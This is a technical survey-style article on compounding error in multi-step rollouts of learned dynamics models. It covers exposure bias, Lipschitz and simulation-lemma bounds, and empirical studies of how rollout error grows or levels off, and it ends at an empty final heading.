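# Compounding error in multi-step rollouts of learned dynamics models

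## What is a rollout, and why does feeding predictions back cause errors to build up?

A dynamics model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the state one time step later. Engineers fit such models to recorded data from robots, games, vehicles and, more recently, interactive video. To predict further ahead, they feed each prediction back into the model as its next input. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*. An early mistake affects every later input, and the gap between the rollout and the real future can widen until the prediction is useless. Researchers call this compounding error.

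In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from rewards. The *state* $s_t$ describes the environment at time $t$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does at time $t$, the *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that scores the result, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action given a state. The environment's true transition function $f$ determines the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Because $f$ is not known exactly, a dynamics model $f_\theta$ is trained to approximate it. The model is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. If the environment is partly random, the model may return a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state.

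The term *world model* commonly means a dynamics model of a rich environment, often of video or of a latent state, which is a compressed description that a network computes from what it observes. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

### One step in training, many steps in use

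The training data consist of recorded transitions: a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. Standard training looks for the parameters that minimise the one-step loss

$$\sum_t \lVert f_\theta(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

A rollout applies the same function recursively:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_0 = s_0 .$$

The inputs in the two lines differ only by a hat. Every input in training is a real state, while in the rollout only the first is real and every later input is the model's own prediction.

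*One-step error* is the error in predicting the next state from real input. *Multi-step error* after $h$ steps is the distance between $\hat{s}_h$ and $s_h$, where both trajectories start from the same state and follow the same actions, as in the set-up of *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026). If the actions weren't fixed, the trajectories could separate simply because the agent acted differently in each.

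Training a model only on real inputs is called *teacher forcing*, which the survey *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. The resulting mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) defined the term in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* for text generators, which learn to predict the next word after human-written words but then must continue from their own. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) identified the main problem as early mistakes, which can lead a model into a part of the state space not covered in training.

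A teacher-forced training curve does not show this buildup of error. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) proved in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that, for a process whose statistics do not change over time, the best one-step predictor has the same teacher-forced error at every horizon.

### What happens off the circle

If a pendulum hangs on a string of length 1 and its position is recorded as horizontal and vertical coordinates, every real position lies on a circle of radius 1. A learned model does not have this constraint built in. If the true next position is (0.6, 0.8) and the model predicts (0.6, 0.82), the error is small, but the predicted point is 1.016 from the pivot, farther than the string reaches. *Training Strategies for Time Series* (Venkatraman, 2017) uses this example to show that nobody can record what happens next from such a position, because the real system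 cannot occupy it.

One-step training doesn't determine what the model returns for that input. Three models could all swing the pendulum through exactly the right angle but treat the radius $r$ differently: one resets it to 1, one leaves it unchanged, and one squares it. Real data lies on the circle, where $r = 1$ and the three models make identical predictions, so they fit any amount of it equally well. Starting from a radius of 1.016, the resetting model returns to the circle after one step, and the model that leaves $r$ unchanged stays at 1.016. The squaring model reaches a radius of about 1.7 after five steps and 7.6 after seven.

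Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) proved this as a theorem in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*. If the best one-step predictor ever produces an input that does not occur in the data, then there are two predictors with the same one-step error but different two-step forecasts. They also trained a linear classifier to tell real inputs from self-generated ones. Its accuracy generally rose with rollout depth, strongly on electricity-transformer readings and only weakly on weather data. How far a rollout strays from familiar inputs evidently depends on the system.

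If the pendulum's state is instead described by its angle and the angle's rate of change, no prediction can leave the circle. But Venkatraman notes that most data come without such a convenient description, and images are the obvious example. In *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, Talvitie observes that an imperfect model of images can give positive probability to images the environment never produces. Once the model samples one, it must predict from a history that no amount of experience could have covered.

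A model with low single-step error can still have very large error over a long rollout. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduces the dynamics model of a system called the Robotic World Model in two versions, one trained by teacher forcing and one trained on its own eight-step rollouts. On short windows, the teacher-forced version is more accurate at a single step. At 368 steps, its relative error is 5.9 times larger, and the rollout-trained version has lower error on all ten recorded episodes. On one held-out pair of episodes, the teacher-forced version has a normalised error of 3.8, compared with 0.94 for a forecast that always repeats the training average.

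The ranking of two models by error can also flip within a few steps. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), a model named SALT has a higher one-step error than another model, LeWM, but plans better. On one pushing task, SALT's rollout error is higher than LeWM's for the first four steps and lower after that.

### Three causes

Three things drive the growth of multi-step error, and discussions often conflate them. *Per-step error* is the new error the model makes at each prediction. *Amplification* is how the dynamics change an existing error, which can grow as nearby states move apart or shrink as they move closer together. *Input shift* is the increase in per-step error when the model runs on inputs unlike its training data.

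A little algebra pulls them apart. Add and subtract the true next state from the *predicted* position, and the error after one more step becomes

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} - s_{k+1} = \big[f_\theta(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - f(\hat{s}_k, a_k)\big] + \big[f(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\big].$$

The left bracket is the new error made at this step, and the right bracket is the old error carried forward by the true dynamics. If the new error never exceeds $\epsilon$, and the dynamics never stretch a distance by more than a factor $L$ (their Lipschitz constant), then the size of the total error obeys $e_{k+1} \le \epsilon + L e_k$. The proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* is similar. It assumes that $\epsilon$ bounds the new error at the states the rollout visits, but training measures the error at real states. Input shift is the difference between these two errors, and the one-step loss does not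 bound it.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) splits the error the other way round, with the *model's* prediction from the real state as the middle term. The new error at each step is then the model's error at a real state, which a test set can measure. But $L$ becomes the Lipschitz constant of the model, which depends on how the model behaves off the data, so input shift now affects the propagated error instead of the new error. Only this version makes sense for the pendulum, because an impossible position has no true successor. It also describes the squaring model rather well, since that model has zero error on the circle and a small radial error roughly doubles at each step.

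Each cause can make a rollout less accurate without the others. For per-step error, the clearest example is random noise. Wang and colleagues simulated a process in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus a random disturbance of variance 1. Their model learned the coefficient almost exactly, as 0.9001, but its mean squared error rose from 0.998 at one step to 5.10 at sixteen. Amplification didn't contribute, because the dynamics shrink existing differences. Neither did input shift, because a linear model with the right coefficient is right for every input. The error grew because the disturbances added up, and a better model of the average would not remove them.

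When the dynamics are nonlinear, noise can also make a rollout of average predictions differ from the true average future, even if every one-step prediction is perfect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a process that squares its current value and adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the best one-step prediction is 0, and feeding that back gives 0 again. The true average after two steps is 1, because squaring makes both positive and negative noise from the first step positive. A model that samples noise at every step avoids this bias, though any single sampled rollout will still diverge from what actually happens.

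In a chaotic system, amplification alone can make a rollout fail, because tiny differences grow exponentially. One example is the rule "double the number and keep the fractional part". If the model has the rule exactly right but the starting value is off by one part in a million, the error doubles each step and after about twenty steps is as large as the range of possible values. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds about ten steps. Every state in such a rollout is possible, unlike the states in a rollout where a pendulum floats off its circle. No training method can do much about this kind of failure. The forecast may still have the right statistics, but it no longer follows the true trajectory.

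Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the system's own dynamics were the strongest factor in the size and shape of the error. They tested three simulated robot tasks with 4 to 15 state variables. This result may not carry over to video, where inputs can differ from the training data in far more ways.

There may be more than one kind of input shift. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) separates error on states that resemble the data from error on states off the data, and argues that training on rollouts reduces only the former. The proof assumes that rollout training never visits the off-data states. This assumption seems too strong in general, because a pendulum rollout visits such states as soon as it leaves the circle. It is more plausible for states that only a planner's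 unusual actions would reach.

### The same problem in imitation learning

Roboticists had already met this problem in behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The policy learns only on states the expert visited, so its first mistake takes it to a state where it has no example to copy, and more mistakes follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, recast multi-step prediction in the same form. The dynamics model corresponds to the cloned policy, its prediction to the action, and the recorded trajectory to the expert.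 The environment just returns the prediction as the next input. The correspondence is imperfect because a human expert can say what to do in a state the policy reached by mistake, while a recording contains only what happened on the real path. Any attempt to train a model on its own mistakes therefore has to find a substitute for the expert's advice.

### What people use rollouts for

A planner can use rollouts to choose actions. It rolls out many candidate action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. In model-predictive control, the agent then executes only the first action, observes the real state and plans again, so errors build up over only one planning horizon. According to Lambert and colleagues, that horizon is 20 to 30 steps in most work.

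Rollouts are also used to train a policy on simulated experience, which saves trials on the real system. The actions are no longer fixed in advance but chosen by the policy in response to predicted states, so a wrong prediction also changes the actions that follow. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure in which a language model stands in for the game. The policy tried the command "dance" in a closet. The model replied that dancing was impossible there but awarded ten points anyway. With that reward in its input, the policy then tried "sing".

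Rollouts are also used to estimate a policy's value, which is its expected total reward, without running the policy in the real environment. If a rollout has drifted, the estimate includes rewards for states the policy would never have reached. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) presents a multi-step method for value estimation and the previous two uses.

In interactive simulation, the rollout is the product, because the model generates the world as a person presses keys. The model in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) makes ten predictions a second, so a minute of play takes 600 consecutive predictions, with no real game running to supply a correct frame.

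## How fast can the error grow?

The recursion $e_{t+1} \le \epsilon + L e_t$ leads to a formula for any number of steps. A rollout starts from a real state, so $e_0 = 0$, and after one step the error is at most $\epsilon$. After two steps it is at most $\epsilon + L\epsilon$, because the dynamics have stretched the first error once and the model has added a new one. Continuing to step $T$ gives

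$$e_T \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $L = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but every term of the sum is $\epsilon$ and the total is $T\epsilon$. With a per-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink with each step, and the total never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 0.9$. At $L = 1$, errors simply add up. Above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and a more accurate model delays that growth by only a few steps. Halving $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.005 moves the step at which the bound reaches 1 from 100 to 200 when $L = 1$, but only from 26 to 32 when $L = 1.1$.

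The value of $L$ depends partly on how often the system is sampled. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) shows that for a body whose state is its position and velocity, $L$ is 1 plus a term roughly proportional to the sampling interval. Frequent sampling therefore brings $L$ close to 1, but a rollout then needs more steps to cover each second. If $L = 1 + c\Delta t$, the amplification over one second approaches $e^c$ as the interval $\Delta t$ shrinks, so finer sampling doesn't remove it.

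### Systems that reach the bound

Venkatraman and colleagues stated the exponential case as a theorem. If the one-step error on the real trajectory is at most $\epsilon$ and the model's Lipschitz constant is $L > 1$, the error after $T$ steps is at most of order $L^T\epsilon$. The proof uses the same recursion, with the model's constant in place of the environment's.

The error can grow exponentially, as in a one-dimensional linear model that multiplies the state by $\hat{A} > 1$ at each step. If the model makes an error $\epsilon$ on the first step and none after that, every later step multiplies the error by $\hat{A}$, so after $T$ more steps it is $\hat{A}^T\epsilon$. With $\hat{A} = 1.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the error reaches 1.07 by step 50.

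The error can reach the whole sum if the model makes the same mistake at every step. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an example in which the real system multiplies the state by $K$, and the model multiplies it by $K$ and then adds a constant $\Delta$. The error after $n$ steps is exactly $\Delta(1 + K + \dots + K^{n-1})$. For $K = 1.1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, this is the 11.6 in the table, so no general bound based on $\epsilon$ and $L$ alone can be smaller.

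A model with $L$ below 1 limits error growth, but Venkatraman points out that its rollouts tend to be uninteresting because the predictions settle towards the mean. For many real problems, the preferable model is near the limit of stability, so a small fitting error can make the learned model unstable.

### Random environments

In a random environment, the rollout and the real future are both probability distributions, so the bound needs a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Formally,

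$$W(\mu_1, \mu_2) = \inf_j \; \mathbb{E}_{(s_1, s_2) \sim j}\,[\,d(s_1, s_2)\,],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states and $j$ ranges over all ways of pairing up the two distributions. If the environment moves an object by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the model moves it by $+1.01$ or $-1.01$, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

Let $\delta(n)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the model's and the environment's state distributions after $n$ steps under the same actions. The theorem assumes that the one-step distance is at most $\Delta$ at every state and for every action. It then gives

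$$\delta(n) \le \Delta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \bar{K}^i, \qquad \bar{K} = \min\{K_F, K_T\},$$

where $K_F$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model and $K_T$ that of the environment. The model here is a random choice among deterministic functions, and $K_F$ is the largest constant among them.

The proof introduces a hybrid trajectory that follows the environment for $n-1$ steps and the model for the last one. By the triangle inequality, $\delta(n)$ is at most the distance from the model's rollout to the hybrid plus the distance from the hybrid to the environment:

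- The rollout and the hybrid apply the same model in the last step, to distributions that were $\delta(n-1)$ apart. The model stretches that distance by at most $K_F$.
- The hybrid and the environment share the same distribution until the last step, where the model and the environment differ by at most $\Delta$.

Together these give $\delta(n) \le K_F\,\delta(n-1) + \Delta$, which is the earlier recursion. A hybrid that follows the model first and the environment last gives the same inequality with $K_T$ in place of $K_F$. Both inequalities hold, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two constants.

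Because of the minimum, a model with $K_F = 0.9$ avoids exponential error growth even when the environment doubles distances, but only with a large one-step error. Two states a distance $d$ apart end up $2d$ apart in the environment after one step and at most $0.9d$ apart in the model, so the model's prediction for at least one of them must be off by at least $0.55d$.

### Accuracy at every state

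As with the two earlier ways of splitting the error, the inequality with $K_F$ requires the model to be accurate at real states, and the one with $K_T$ requires it to be accurate at the rollout's own states. Asadi and colleagues cover both cases by requiring accuracy at every state and action.

No dataset can establish a limit on the model's maximum error. A test set measures an average over recorded transitions, and an average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 on one transition in a hundred and none on the rest. A test set also doesn't limit the error at states missing from the data, as the pendulum showed. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) likewise criticizes bounds that use the maximum error, because a limit on that error is hard to achieve and hard to assess.

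The inequality with $K_F$ is less demanding, but not by as much as it seems, because it still requires the model to be accurate along the real trajectory that the *planned* actions would produce, and those actions may be quite unlike the recorded ones.

### Why actual growth can be much slower

The bounds add up the sizes of the errors and ignore their signs. Suppose $L = 1$ and each step adds an error of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ at random. After 50 steps the typical error is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$, while the bound is 0.5. The error reaches 0.5 only if the model errs in the same direction at every step.

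Lipschitz bounds also assume that every step stretches the error by the largest possible factor. This can greatly overstate the growth, as in Fan and Ramadge's example of a moving body. With a sampling interval of 0.1, its Lipschitz constant is about 1.05, which over 200 steps allows an initial error to grow by a factor of roughly 22,000. The actual factor is at most about 20. The growth is linear because an initial velocity error makes the position drift at a steady rate, while an initial position error stays the same size.

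Walls can have a similar effect. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent tries to move up from either of two neighbouring cells. If an obstacle blocks one of the moves, the distance between the two positions grows from 1 grid step to 2. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, and the bound roughly doubles at every step. The actual error can't exceed the size of the grid, and in any bounded system it must eventually level off even if the bound keeps growing.

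### Constraining the model's Lipschitz constant

A smaller Lipschitz constant gives a smaller bound, so it is natural to limit the constant during training. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs, so limiting the weights limits the network's constant. Asadi and colleagues tried this on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (15,000 recorded transitions) and swinging up a pendulum (10,000). For each limit on the weights, they trained 20 models and kept the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy on fairly long rollouts from that model and tested it in the real simulator.

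An intermediate limit on the Lipschitz constant gave the best policies on both tasks. Luo and colleagues explain that a model whose constant is too small may be unable to fit dynamics that stretch distances more than the constant allows. In the extreme case, a model with a constant of zero predicts the same state whatever its input, so it amplifies no error but its predictions are useless.

This is decent evidence that the constraint helps, but it shows less clearly why. The experiment measured the final policy's reward, not the growth of rollout error. Limiting weights is also a common way to prevent overfitting, so the better models may have had lower one-step error on new data.

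### From wrong states to wrong values

For planning and policy training, a wrong state matters only if it leads to a wrong estimate of reward. Written out, the *value* of a policy from state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so researchers call this number the *effective horizon*. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps.

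Asadi and colleagues carry their bound over to values for the simple case of one available action and a reward that depends only on the state. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, then

$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar{K})},$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the value under the model. As Luo and colleagues restate it, the result holds for $\bar{K} < 1/\gamma$. If $\bar{K}$ is well below 1, the bound grows in proportion to the effective horizon, and at $\bar{K} = 1$ it grows with the square. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit $1/\gamma$ is only about 1.01, so a constant of 1.1 gives no finite bound at all.

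The older and better-known result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. It needs no notion of distance between states. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest $L_1$ distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which is the sum of the differences in probability over all possible next states. Half of it, the *total variation distance*, is the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in predicted reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma is

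$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term contains the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong transition can remove all the reward that would have followed, up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and such an error can occur at each of the roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that matter. A wrong reward prediction affects only the reward at that step, so its term has no square.

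Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the lemma overcounts. It charges for a fresh $\epsilon_T/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long horizon this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. This gives

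$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

Suppose the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step and predicts rewards perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where no value can exceed 100, the old bound is 99 and the new one is about 50. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the old bound is 9,990, about ten times the largest possible value, and the new one is 909.

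Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved further using these quantities alone, because they give an example that matches it exactly. In their example, the real system stays forever in a state with reward 1. At each step in that state, the model has probability $\epsilon_T/2$ of moving to a state with reward 0, which it never leaves.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's work as evidence that the dependence on the horizon is structurally tight, and concludes that improvements must come from the training objective. That seems right for small errors, since the old lemma is the best linear approximation to the new bound. For larger errors, though, Lobel and Parr improved the bound substantially through analysis alone.

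A different training objective can give a linear bound. Luo and colleagues describe methods that train the model so that whole rollouts have the same distribution of transitions as real trajectories. The value bound then multiplies the model's error by $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of its square. However, this error is measured on rollouts, so it already includes any compounding. A second term, for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, still grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Luo and colleagues are therefore too generous in considering compounding error solved in this sense.

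### Which distance to use

Total variation works poorly for deterministic systems with continuous states because, as Fan and Ramadge note, it equals 1 whenever two deterministic predictions differ at all. If a model predicts the position of a robot's hand, total variation is 1 whether the prediction is off by a millimetre or by several metres, and the simulation lemma is useless in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is one millimetre in the first case and several metres in the second.

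Wasserstein bounds assume smoothness, meaning that nearby states have similar consequences, while total variation bounds need only bounded rewards. Fan and Ramadge doubt that nearby states usually have similar values, because a slight push to a robot's leg can decide whether it falls and loses all its later reward. They also warn that bounds that assume a smooth value function and seem to grow only linearly with the horizon can grow quadratically, because the value function's Lipschitz constant can itself be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

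Asadi and colleagues compared the distances on 100,000 randomly generated ten-state problems, each with a random model. When the reward was the state's index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, Wasserstein error was the best guide to value error. When rewards were random, it had no advantage.

### Bounds that use the average error on the data

Both kinds of bound so far require a small error at every state. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this with the average error on the training distribution. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, $\hat\pi$ the policy computed from the model, and $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with. Their theorem is

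$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{oc} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_{prd}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{prd}$ is the average $L_1$ error on the data, $C$ is the range of possible costs, and $\epsilon_{oc}$ is how much worse $\hat\pi$ is than $\pi'$ inside the model. The bound still contains the squared horizon, but it also has a new factor, $c_\pi$. This is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits the pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. If $\pi$ spends a tenth of its time on a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data, $c_\pi$ is at least 100. If that pair never occurs in the data, $c_\pi$ is infinite.

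No method can avoid $c_{\pi'}$, since nobody can expect to match a policy that visits states missing from the data. $c_{\hat\pi}$ is more troublesome, because the policy $\hat\pi$ doesn't exist yet when the data are collected. Ross and Bagnell removed this factor by alternating between running the current policy on the real system and refitting the model to all the data so far. In a simulated helicopter hovering task, a model fitted once led to good control with only one of three ways of collecting data, while the alternating method succeeded with all three.

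For value estimates, Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapts their result to rollouts of $T$ steps with rewards between 0 and $M$:

$$\text{average value error} \le \frac{M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t - \gamma^T)\;\mathbb{E}_t\,\lVert P - \hat{P}\rVert_1 .$$

$P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the true and predicted next-state distributions, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the real environment at step $t$. The weight $\gamma^t - \gamma^T$ shrinks towards the end of the rollout because less reward remains for a late mistake to affect. The formula supports the common practice of minimising one-step error, at least on the states that the policy reaches.

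The bound also assumes that a rollout never recovers from a wrong state. Talvitie's counterexample is a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves back and forth. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. In rollouts from the model with the lowest possible one-step error, a misplaced bullseye produces an unfamiliar image, the next prediction is worse, and within a few steps the targets are likely to vanish. Another model makes the same one-step errors on real images but still makes sensible predictions from its own flawed ones, so its targets stay intact. The bound is the same for both models, but only the second is useful for planning.

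## What do measurements show about when error grows and when it levels off?

To measure multi-step error, researchers start the model from a real state in a recorded trajectory it wasn't trained on, feed in the recorded actions, and compare the rollout with the recording at every step. Lambert and colleagues use the squared error, after rescaling each state variable to run from 0 to 1 so that a speed with large values doesn't outweigh a small angle. They report the median over the test trajectories along with the 65th and 95th percentiles, because a few rollouts can have much larger errors than the typical one.

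Replaying recorded actions produces less error than letting the policy choose its actions from the predicted states. Switching to the policy's choices raised the error about tenfold on all three of Lambert and colleagues' simulated robot tasks.

An error of 0.1 may be good or bad, depending on how hard the system is to predict, so an error curve needs a baseline. Lambert and colleagues include a linear model and a "zero model" that predicts zero for every variable at every step. Other simple baselines predict the starting state or the average of the training data at every step.

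Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, compare a model with itself instead. Their *compounding ratio* at step $k$ is

$$\mathrm{CR}_k = \frac{e_k^{\text{rollout}}}{e_k^{\text{TF}}},$$

where the numerator is the rollout's error at step $k$ and the denominator is the same model's error at the same step when its inputs are the recorded states (TF stands for teacher forcing). If a drone makes a sharp turn at step 40, both errors rise, and the division largely cancels this out. What remains is the extra error from running the model on its own predictions. Their second measure, the *error rate*, is the average increase in rollout error from one step to the next, $\mathrm{ER}_k = \mathbb{E}[e_k - e_{k-1}]$. It gives the speed of growth at each point of the rollout.

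The error rate and the compounding ratio are both useful, but neither isolates a fault in the model. Rao and colleagues describe the error rate as the new error added at each step, which is correct only if earlier errors neither grow nor shrink. The compounding ratio can be high even when the model has no fault. In the noisy process that Wang and colleagues simulated, a practically perfect model has a ratio of about 2.3 at step 16, just because the noise adds up. But a model that always predicts the average has a ratio of exactly 1, because its input doesn't affect its predictions.

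The ratio is also unreliable early in a rollout, when both errors are small. It can fall below 1, meaning the rollout is more accurate than the teacher-forced predictions. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model's own smooth path may be easier to continue than the real one.

### Stable systems level off

The first broad study of what shapes these curves is the one by Lambert and colleagues. Its core is an artificial system with three state variables and one action,

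$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is a little random noise. All three eigenvalues of the matrix $A$ equal a chosen number $\rho$, which sets how fast the system forgets a disturbance. If $\rho$ is below 1, disturbances eventually die out and the system is stable. If it is above 1, they grow. For each value of $\rho$, the researchers trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others.

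For stable systems, the error fell over the first few steps and then stayed flat rather than compounding. Accuracy worsened quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the numbers grew too fast to plot.

The error falls, even though each prediction builds on earlier mistakes, because the signal to be predicted fades. The influence of the starting state drops below 0.0001 after about 7 steps at $\rho = 0.1$, 22 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 168 at $\rho = 0.9$. Lambert and colleagues found that the time the error takes to settle is proportional to these step counts, at least for values of $\rho$ up to 0.5. By then, only the system's response to recent actions remains, which the network can't predict because the experiment draws a new random $B$ for every trajectory. When the researchers set $B$ to zero, the error fell by a factor of about 100, but the shape of the curve stayed much the same.

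The baselines also show that the curve flattens because the system's state no longer depends on where it started. On this system, the linear model and even the zero model did about as well as the neural network, so the flat part of the curve is not evidence that the network can predict far ahead.

Other changes to the artificial system affected the level of the error more than its growth. Extra noise raised the level at which the error settled but did not make rollouts diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made the error compound rapidly, but a larger matrix also stretches disturbances more. Once the researchers capped the stretching, larger systems had a higher error from the start, but it grew no faster. Neither training on more than about ten trajectories nor using a larger network helped much.

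The robot tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and moving a robot arm to a target. The error curves were similar for the first two, which both involve balancing around an unstable point, but different for the arm. The choice of model had a less consistent effect. Lambert and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles, and networks that predict the next state with networks that predict the change in state, and no variant was best on every task. Replacing each of the arm's joint angles with its sine and cosine, which removes the jump at a full turn, lowered the error substantially.

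They also tested the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos whose state stays within a bounded region. The error stopped growing at about the size of the gap between the two lobes the system circles. With an error that large, the forecast can't be used to tell which lobe the system is in. Lambert and colleagues say that in most of their cases, too, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

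### Explosions that come from the model

Lambert and colleagues concluded that a system's dynamics often matter much more than the model's design. That was fair for the designs they compared, which were mostly small feedforward networks, but later work found design choices that determine whether a rollout on the same system explodes.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained models of simulated walking and running robots with and without *layer normalization*, which rescales a network's internal values to a fixed overall size. For a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the predicted states began to grow uncontrollably after around 10 steps without layer normalization, and the error became very large. Layer normalization kept the predicted states bounded.

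The network predicts the change in state by multiplying $k$ normalised internal values by a weight matrix $W$. Normalisation fixes the length of the vector of those values at $\sqrt{k}$, so one step can move the predicted state by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W \rVert$. Over $H$ steps the prediction can move by at most $H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W \rVert$, which rules out exponential growth, though the prediction can still be wrong within that range. The real robot's state never grows without bound, so the explosion in predictions must have come from the network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

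Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a similar split. In a graph world model, the state is a network of connected nodes, which might represent software agents, tools or tasks, and the model predicts how every node changes. They simulated graphs of 50 nodes with eight numbers per node, in seven layouts from a simple chain to a graph with every pair connected. Although the simulated states stay bounded, the simplest graph model, a graph convolutional network (GCN), diverged in 10 of 21 runs. On one layout with a few highly connected hubs, its average squared error was 0.59 after one step, 248 after eight and about $4 \times 10^{23}$ after 32. Most of the other models stayed near 0.0003 at 32 steps.

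Song and Cai also derive a factor that should limit error growth per step, which is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's connection matrix times the size of the model's weights. They report that error tends to grow faster in runs with a larger factor. But for the fully connected graph, where the factor averages about 225, the median error didn't grow between steps 4 and 32, and for the other layouts the median growth or decline was under 1% per step. One reason may be that the GCN's formula divides by the number of connections, which reduces the largest eigenvalue to 1 for every graph.

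The GCN was unstable, and denser connections made its error much larger. In random graphs, increasing the chance of a link between two nodes from 2% to 20% raised its 32-step error from 0.22 to about $2 \times 10^{31}$, while the error of a stable, better-designed graph model stayed near 0.0006.

These results fit the error-growth recursion when it uses the model's Lipschitz constant instead of the environment's. A model that has learned the dynamics well shares their stability or instability, but a badly behaved model can add instability that the dynamics don't have.

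### Growth that neither explodes nor stops

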